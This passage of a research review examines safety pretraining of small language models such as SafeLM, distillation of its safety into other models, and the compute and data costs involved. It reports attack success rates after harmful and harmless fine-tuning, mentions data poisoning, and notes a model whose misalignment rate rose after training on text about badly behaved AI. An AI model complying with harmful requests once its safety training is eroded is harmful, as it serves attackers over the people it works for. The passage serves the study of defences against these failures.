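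Other results are consistent with this. Sam and colleagues trained four models on 600 billion tokens each, and all four scored between 19.7% and 22.9% on CommonsenseQA and between 4.9% and 7.4% on GSM8K. One of the four was trained only on safe pages, with no rewritten text or refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* compared SafeLM with a standard 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on only 100 billion tokens, a sixth as many as SafeLM. SafeLM scored higher, with 51.73% against 47.56% on six tests of knowledge and common sense, and the researchers attribute this to its larger token count. SafeLM scored lower than the model trained on 18 times as many tokens.

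Some of the 26-point gap on GSM8K presumably comes from better training data, not just more of it. Hugging Face trained SmolLM2 in several stages, mixed in specialised mathematics, code and instruction data, and adjusted the mixture at each stage based on the results of the previous one. It also built new datasets where it judged the existing ones too small or too poor. No experiment separates the effect of the better data from that of the extra tokens, but neither has anything to do with safety.

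These results don't prove that safety pretraining leaves benchmark scores intact. The control scores close to guessing on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so its scores there had little room to fall, and a safety-pretrained model with SmolLM2's training budget might lose several points or none. The makers' 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages equal about a sixth of SafeLM's training budget but less than 1% of SmolLM2's. A developer at SmolLM2's scale would have to write far more safety text, repeat the existing text, or accept a smaller proportion of it, whose effect on ASR nobody has measured.

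### Teaching a standard model with SafeLM's predictions

Shang and colleagues wanted a model with SmolLM2's skills and SafeLM's resistance to fine-tuning. They used on-policy distillation, with the SafeLM base model as the guide, or teacher. Its parameters never change. The model in training, or student, is a standard model. Training repeats these steps:

1. The student receives a prompt from SafeLM's own safety data (the rewritten pages, refusal conversations and moral education articles) and writes two responses of up to 256 tokens.
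2. At each position in a response, both models compute the probability of every possible next token, given what the student has written so far.
3. A loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from SafeLM's, over the student's 16 most likely tokens, and the update moves the student towards SafeLM.
4. The student also trains on ordinary example conversations, including safety examples, so that it keeps its ability to follow instructions. The distillation loss has a weight of 0.7 and this one 0.3.

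The loss at position $l$ is the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l\,\|\,q_l)=\sum_v p_l(v)\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)},$$

where $p_l(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $q_l(v)$ is SafeLM's. Suppose the student has written half a sentence of a harmful answer. It gives 60% to a word that carries on and 40% to a word that turns back, while SafeLM gives them 10% and 90%. The loss is 0.75. If the student moves to 20% and 80%, the loss falls to 0.04.

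The student is therefore corrected at the points where it goes wrong. SafeLM's own answers would seldom contain a half-written harmful sentence, so a student that only copied them would get little practice at abandoning one. In one published example, the student apologised but still supplied the harmful information at step 250 of training, and by step 500 it refused outright.

| Student | Safety training | Mean ASR before → after GSM8K | Mean capability |
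|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Ordinary post-training | 2.58% → 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Distillation, teacher with safety post-training only | 1.78% → 15.82% | 48.12% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Distillation on SafeLM's answers | 0.31% → 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Distillation from SafeLM on the student's answers | 0.16% → 5.16% | 48.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary post-training | 0.55% → 18.74% | 51.29% |
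| Llama-3.2-3B | Distillation from SafeLM on the student's answers | 1.70% → 11.57% | 51.10% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary post-training | 0.47% → 16.66% | 52.08% |
| Llama-3-8B | Distillation from SafeLM on the student's answers | 0.44% → 11.86% | 54.51% |

For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 5.00 points after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with 11.58 points with ordinary post-training. Protection did not last when the teacher lacked safety pretraining or when the student copied SafeLM's answers, so the benefit requires both SafeLM as the teacher and text the student writes itself.

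The student scores 48.20%, compared with 48.00% for SmolLM2 after ordinary post-training, so there is no average loss in capability. Shang and colleagues stress that the student far exceeds SafeLM's 27.42%, but SmolLM2 had that capability before distillation began. The student is also safer than the equally capable standard model, which addresses the concern about weak models.

The Llama students needed an extra step because Llama splits text into tokens differently from SafeLM. A word that is one token in one model may be two in the other. The researchers therefore grouped the tokens that cover the same stretch of text and compared the models' probabilities group by group. When they paired tokens by position instead, the 3-billion-parameter student finished with an ASR of 23.58%, worse than with ordinary post-training.

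Both Llama students improved on average, but the larger one's gain comes mostly from one benchmark. Its attack success rate (ASR) on TDC fell from 28% to 10%, which accounts for 4.5 of the 4.8 points by which distillation beat ordinary post-training. TDC scores change in steps of two points, which suggests that the benchmark has only fifty prompts, so the drop would be about nine answers. On JailbreakBench, the distilled model did slightly worse, at 18% against 15%. The 3-billion-parameter student improved on all four benchmarks.

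The student's protection also weakens faster than SafeLM's as the share of harmful data rises. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on a different set of harmful requests with a different judge. With no harmful data, the 1.7-billion-parameter student complied 21.4% of the time and the ordinary model 38.4%. With 10% harmful data, they complied 51.0% and 57.4% of the time, and at 20% and above their rates were about the same. SafeLM complied 23.2% of the time with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%.

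### Paying once for early safety training

If safety can pass from one model to another, a developer might pay for safety pretraining once and reuse it. Let $P$ be the cost of the safety-pretrained teacher and $q$ the cost of one distillation. Spread over $n$ students, each carries

$$\frac{P}{n}+q,$$

so the pretraining share shrinks as more models use the same teacher. The capability account changes as well. Each student begins as a standard base model, so it loses nothing through its base, and only a loss during distillation can count against it. For the three students above, that loss was at most 0.2 points on average.

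Other uses of the method show that the loss of capability isn't always so small. SafeLM processes only text, but using it as a teacher also protected a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts images. After harmless fine-tuning on science questions, that model's ASR rose from 0% to 8.82%, while a version with ordinary safety fine-tuning reached 33.26%. The model taught by SafeLM was also better at reading text in images (74.50% against 64.56%). Another trial used a teacher whose developers had removed text on hazardous biology from its pretraining data. The student's lack of this knowledge held up better under later fine-tuning than that of a model trained with a standard unlearning method, but its average capability score was lower (51.43% against 56.94%).

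The study lacks the comparisons needed to tell whether reuse lowers the total alignment tax. It has no student trained directly on SafeLM's safety documents without SafeLM as a teacher. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents from a short stage of training at the end, so the documents might account for much of the benefit here too. If they did, a developer could skip the safety-pretrained model and pay only for the text. The students also trained on the full set of ordinary safety examples, so the results don't show that distillation would let a developer use fewer. The four capability benchmarks don't measure needless refusals, and a student that copies SafeLM's predictions might copy some of its odd refusals.

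To use the method, a developer also needs access to the teacher's probabilities for individual tokens and to prompts from its safety data. SafeLM's makers released the model and the datasets, so both are available. A company that kept its safety-pretrained model private could reuse it across its own products, but outsiders couldn't reuse it.

### Attacks on SafeLM

In *Beyond Safe Data*, the Tsinghua researchers also compared SafeLM with their own safety-verdict method. SafeLM, their standard model and their verdict model each refused nearly all direct harmful requests. But when the researchers attacked the finished models in two ways, SafeLM and the standard model both had high attack success rates, while the verdict model had the lowest rate in every test.

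The result is plausible, since Sam and colleagues had found that the timing of safety data made no clear difference to how well one of these attacks worked under ordinary sampling, even for a model trained without the rewritten pages or refusals. But it doesn't measure the effect of SafeLM's pretraining, because the Tsinghua models had different post-training, which included examples of recovering from a harmful opening, and were trained on a sixth as much text. The Tsinghua study's judge also counted any sign of willingness as compliance, even a discussion of the request without a firm refusal.

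The researchers then fine-tuned each model on harmful requests with harmful answers. The ASR of both SafeLM and the standard model rose above 75%, even with the roughly 30 reminder examples in the data. This is compatible with the much lower figures from Shang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning data were mostly harmless mathematics. SafeLM seems to resist harmless fine-tuning well and fine-tuning with a moderate share of harmful data partly, but it does not resist fine-tuning on data that are almost entirely harmful.

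With SafeBeam, attacks on the model still succeeded more than 60% of the time. This may understate SafeBeam's effectiveness, because the released model's name suggests that it was trained without the harm-warning token.

### What one small model can show

The outside testers had no stake in SafeLM's success, which removes one source of doubt. But both groups tested the product of a single training run. They agree that this model refuses direct requests, but their tests can't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the recipe with another random seed. A comparison with SmolLM2 can't isolate the effect of the recipe either. To do that, an outside group would need to take a model pretrained on the same number of tokens of raw data and give it the same post-training and tests as SafeLM.

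The Tsinghua researchers call SafeLM the only publicly available safety-pretrained model, and Shang and colleagues say they used only one teacher because of this shortage. At least one related model is now available to test, dlab-spp's *filtered 1.7b base*, which has the same architecture as SafeLM and was pretrained on about 100 billion tokens. Its makers masked the loss on documents labelled unsafe, so the model read those documents without learning to predict them. Using it as a teacher would show whether filtering alone produces safety that can be passed on to other models, or whether SafeLM's rewritten pages and refusals are also necessary.

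The limitation on model size is harder to fix. Nobody outside has tested a larger safety-pretrained model of this kind, so the only outside evidence on larger models comes from the distillation results, which show what SafeLM can pass on. After the mathematics fine-tuning, distillation gave a lower attack success rate than ordinary post-training, by 9.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 7.2 at 3 billion and 4.8 at 8 billion. The change from SmolLM2 to Llama may explain the first drop in this advantage, because the students no longer shared SafeLM's tokens or architecture. It can't explain the second drop, but that could be chance because the 8-billion figure is based on so few prompts.

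## What the extra training costs in data and compute

Before anyone can fine-tune a safety-pretrained model or distil from it, its developer has to prepare the safety text and train the model on it. Researchers usually disclose how much text they prepared but less often disclose the hours or dollars they spent, so readers often have to calculate the cost themselves.

| Study | Text prepared | Tools | Model trained |
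|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 600 billion tokens scored, 100 billion rewritten | 7B scorer and a small classifier, 8B rewriter | 1.7B, on 600 billion tokens |
| *Beyond Safe Data* | 100 billion tokens labelled, segment by segment | 0.6B classifier | 1.7B, on 100 billion tokens |
| Tice and colleagues | 11 billion tokens written from scratch, half of them about misaligned AI | Six language models | 6.9B, on 550 billion tokens |

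### Scoring, rewriting and labelling

A common rule of thumb is that training a model on one token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, while merely reading a token takes about two. If a scorer with $n$ parameters reads $T_s$ tokens, and the model being trained has $N$ parameters and sees $T$ tokens, then

$$\frac{\text{scoring}}{\text{training}}\approx\frac{2\,n\,T_s}{6\,N\,T}.$$

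Maini and colleagues scored their corpus with a 7-billion-parameter model and then trained SafeLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters. If the scorer read all 600 billion tokens, finding the harmful text took about 1.4 times as much compute as training SafeLM. Rewriting added roughly another 0.5 times the training compute, assuming the source pages were about as long as the new ones. Both estimates are probably low, because the scorer also had to read long instructions with each page and write a reason for its score, and models write text much less efficiently than they read it.

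This overhead depends heavily on the size of the model being trained. The scorer does the same work whatever the size of the model, so for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, scoring and rewriting together would take about 5% of the training compute. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments, which therefore greatly overstate the share of compute a large developer would use for this kind of data preparation.

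A smaller scorer also reduces compute. *Beyond Safe Data* used a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, which by the same formula took about 12% as much arithmetic as training the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers compared it with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that used SafeLM's scoring instructions. On a combined measure of accuracy on safe and unsafe text, the small classifier scored 93.8 to the larger model's 80.2 on responses, and 76.5 to its 79.0 on requests. These tests are better suited to chat-moderation classifiers than to ones that grade web pages, but they suggest that developers don't need a large model for labelling.

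Verdicts have a cost that documents don't, because the finished model also writes them into its answers. With a limit of 100 words per segment, 100 billion tokens of text need at least about 750 million verdicts. Each verdict takes at least three tokens (an opening mark, the word and a closing mark), which adds about 2% to the text. The developer pays for that extra 2% for as long as people use the model, and for a popular assistant the total could eventually exceed the one-off cost of labelling.

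A developer might save money by covering only part of the corpus. In the timing study by Sam and colleagues, a delayed start worked at least as well as an immediate one with ordinary sampling. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining would need only 40% as much of the safety mixture, so it could cut the cost of rewriting by more than half. It wouldn't cut the cost of scoring, because those models trained only on safe pages in the early phase, and a developer has to score pages to find the safe ones. A developer would save on scoring only by starting with raw web text and adding safety data later, as Tice and colleagues did with a different kind of document.

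### A worked example

In Tice and colleagues' study, one full training run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or a little over three days on their cluster of 256 Nvidia GH200 processors. They estimate that this cost $35,000, assuming $1.75 per GPU-hour. They also report paying about $500 for roughly a billion synthetic tokens, using the discounted batch services of OpenAI and Google.

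The model with good examples throughout was trained on 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining, in addition to the usual text. The table below estimates the compute and data cost of each part, assuming that every token takes the same compute and that all the synthetic text cost the same per token as the one billion tokens whose price is known.

| Item | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
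|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run, with post-training | about 554 billion | 20,000 | $35,000 |
| Training on good examples throughout | 5.5 billion | 200 | $350 |
| Writing those examples | 5.5 billion | paid per token | $2,750 |
| Short final stage, half synthetic and half replayed | 1 billion | 36 | $63 |
| Writing the examples for the final stage | 0.5 billion | paid per token | $250 |
| All supervised fine-tuning | 4 billion | 144 | $250 |
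| Safety conversations within it | 0.28 billion | 10 | $18 |

The 200 hours are about 1% of the run. The six-operations rule, combined with the 449 trillion operations per second that the researchers measured on each processor, gives about 140 hours, so 200 is, if anything, an overestimate.

Writing the documents cost roughly eight times as much as training on them. Together, these bring the early intervention to about $3,100, or 9% of the run's cost. That is still a low price for what the intervention provides, since the full set of documents for one test scenario costs about a dollar.

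Removing safety conversations from fine-tuning would save far fewer tokens than the 5.5 billion that the documents added. These conversations make up 150,000 of the 2.15 million in the fine-tuning mixture, or 7%. If they are as long as the others, they account for about 0.28 billion of the 4 billion fine-tuning tokens, or one twentieth of what the documents added. The true figure is probably lower, since the appendix lists only about 110,000 safety conversations, and the 4 billion tokens include multiple-choice questions replayed from midtraining. Even removing all supervised fine-tuning, which would leave no assistant, would save only 4 billion tokens.

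Adding the documents in a short final stage narrows the gap in size with the safety data and kept most of the benefit. That stage uses a billion tokens, three to four times the size of the safety data. Adding them during midtraining took only half a billion tokens, less than twice the size of the safety data, but the effect survived post-training less well.

The gap might close, because misalignment rates usually stabilized early in midtraining. If the 8.4 billion midtraining tokens before the first misalignment check were enough, the model would need only about 84 million synthetic tokens, fewer than the safety conversations contain. The developer would still need those conversations to cover misuse.

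Dropping the safety-related pairs from preference optimisation would save only around three GPU-hours per run. Each run took five hours on six Nvidia B200 processors, and about a tenth of the preference pairs concerned safety.

Counting human labour could change the result. Tice and colleagues took their safety conversations from public datasets, so they paid nobody to write them, but a commercial developer may have to commission examples, check them and settle disagreements about the right answers. The early documents cost $3,100, or about two cents for each of the 150,000 safety conversations. If the documents let a developer write 10% fewer conversations, they would save money once each conversation cost more than about 21 cents to produce. This assumes that the documents cover the same risks as the conversations.

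The early work also takes labour, and neither team estimates its cost. Tice and colleagues assembled 136 articles, essays and podcast transcripts as source material and wrote the prompts that turned them into scenarios and documents. Maini and colleagues read examples from across their harm scale before settling on the rewriting prompts, and had to work around Llama models that broke the required output format about a quarter of the time. This labour grows with the number of behaviours a developer wants to teach, but hardly at all with the size of the model.

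In a pipeline like this one, alignment pretraining can't save enough on fine-tuning compute to cover its own cost. Any net saving has to come from better capability, fewer needless refusals, less labour or safety that lasts longer.

### Larger models

The balance between writing and training shifts as models grow. The price of writing a document doesn't depend on which model will read it, while the compute for training on it rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At the prices above, the two are equal for a model of about 55 billion parameters. If synthetic documents make up 1% of the training text, the total extra cost for a model with $N$ billion parameters, as a share of its pretraining cost, is about

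$$1\%\times\left(1+\frac{55}{N}\right).$$

That gives 9% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and under 2% at 70 billion.

It isn't clear that larger models need 1%. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of model and corpus size. They cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training examples, which found that attackers needed a nearly constant number of examples as models grew. If the same is true of good examples, 5.5 billion tokens could be enough for a corpus like Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, even though they would make up less than 0.1% of it. If 1% is still needed, a developer at that scale would need 59 billion tokens, which would cost about $30,000 to write at the same price.

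### When post-training takes more of the compute

The worked example comes from a pipeline with very little post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation together used about 170 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the total. Commercial developers now add long stages of reinforcement learning, which leaves more post-training that early alignment might shorten.

Let $s$ be the share of all compute that goes to post-training, $f$ the fraction of post-training that teaches safety, $r$ the fraction of that safety training which the early documents make unnecessary, and $\alpha$ the cost of the documents as a share of pretraining. The documents save compute overall if $r f s>\alpha(1-s)$, or

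$$s>\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+r f}.$$

The table shows how large post-training's share would have to be if $f$ is 7%, as in the fine-tuning mixture above. The rows that include writing count its dollar cost as if it were compute.

| How the documents are added | Post-training share needed if they replace all safety training | If they replace half |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout, training cost only | 12.5% | 22% |
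| Throughout, with writing | 56% | 72% |
| Short final stage, training cost only | 2.5% | 5% |
| Short final stage, with writing | 11% | 20% |

Tice and colleagues write that pretraining typically accounts for the majority of compute in modern models, citing 2025 reports by the Olmo and DeepSeek teams. A majority for pretraining puts $s$ below 50%. That rules out a compute saving from adding documents throughout the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model if writing the documents is counted, but it leaves room for a saving from adding them only in the short final stage. The share differs between developers, though. A company whose reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining would pass every threshold in the table except those for documents added throughout training with writing included.

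The 7% is the weakest part of this calculation. Much reinforcement learning rewards correct answers in mathematics and code, so safety may take a far smaller fraction of the compute than of the conversations. If $f$ were 1%, adding documents throughout pretraining would break even only if post-training took half of all compute, even if writing the documents were free and they replaced all the safety training. However, safety training by reinforcement learning uses more compute per example than supervised fine-tuning, because the model has to write answers and another model usually has to judge them.

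A larger post-training stage also gives the early alignment more time to wear off. None of the three teams in the first table used reinforcement learning, so a developer can't yet assume that $r$ stays the same as $s$ rises. Tice and colleagues also ask whether pretraining interventions still improve models that have had far more post-training compute than theirs.

### Several models from one base, and one change of mind

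Developers often fine-tune one base model into several products, such as a general assistant, a coding model and a customer-service agent. If the early work costs $F$ and $n$ products share the base, each product's share is $F/n$. In the worked example, adding documents throughout pretraining costs about $3,100, and each product saves at most $18 in supervised fine-tuning compute, so about 170 products would have to share the base before the compute savings covered the cost. Adding documents only in the short final stage costs about $310, and about 17 products would be enough. If each product also saved $1,000 of labour on safety examples, four products would cover the cost of adding documents throughout.

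When several products share a base model, they split the cost of the extra training, but each one inherits any loss of capability. If the documents make the base model worse at school science, every product built on it starts out with the same weakness. A developer with many products therefore has more reason to test the base model carefully and tune the mixture.

The benefits of alignment pretraining may also go to someone other than the developer who pays for it. SafeLM's clearest advantage appeared after further fine-tuning on harmless data, which outsiders usually do when the model is open. A company that sells fine-tuning through its own service can recover some of the cost, but a few dozen reminder examples may already be enough for it.

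A developer may also change its mind about how the model should behave. Policies on political questions, medical advice or adult content change often. A developer can alter fine-tuning data in an afternoon, but it can't remove documents from a model already trained on them. Suppose a developer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model needs three versions of the intended behaviour over the product's life. If the documents are spread throughout pretraining, three complete runs would cost about $114,000. If the developer instead keeps one standard base and adds a short final training stage for each version, the total would be under $37,000, including the repeated post-training.

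Tice and colleagues are optimistic that minor changes to their data mixture would remove most of the capability loss. At this scale, trying each change costs another $35,000 if the documents are added throughout pretraining, but only about $600, including post-training and new documents, if they are added in the final stage.

A developer might avoid a new pretraining run by training the existing model on new documents. Some evidence suggests this could work. When Tice and colleagues trained a finished standard base model on half a billion tokens about badly behaved AI, its misalignment rate on the matched questions rose from 45% to 73.5%. But that model had not been pretrained on alignment documents. Reversing the effect of 5.5 billion tokens of them could be harder, as Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity suggests. The durability that reduces repair work would then also make deliberate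 revision more expensive.

This suggests that dispositions a developer never expects to revise, such as not deceiving the people who oversee the model, are reasonable candidates for pretraining. Rules about which requests to refuse change more often and probably belong in later training. SafeLM's refusal conversations don't fit this division well, because they build one judgement of what counts as harmful into the corpus. A stricter or looser threshold would require new rewriting and a new training run, though developers could reuse the existing page scores.

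### What developers have disclosed

Commercial developers have said more about removing text before training than about adding it. *Beyond Safe Data* cites the technical reports of Meta's Llama team (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) for filtering out toxic or otherwise harmful documents. Researchers at Anthropic also published work in 2025 on filtering pretraining data to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. Filtering usually takes less compute than adding text, since it needs a classifier but no rewriting.

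OpenAI's account of its midtraining experiments on a model similar to o4-mini is the most direct disclosure about adding alignment data, but it describes preliminary research, not the training recipe for a product. The experiments on Gemini 3 Flash came after supervised fine-tuning, so they can't show how much data or compute a change to pretraining would take.

The most detailed figures for the extra data and compute come from Tice and colleagues, whose model is far smaller than commercial models. To repeat the calculation for a commercial model, an outsider would need to know post-training's share of the compute, the fraction of post-training spent on safety, and how much of that safety training the developer dropped after adding alignment data earlier in training. A developer could publish the first two from its own records but would have to run experiments to find the third.
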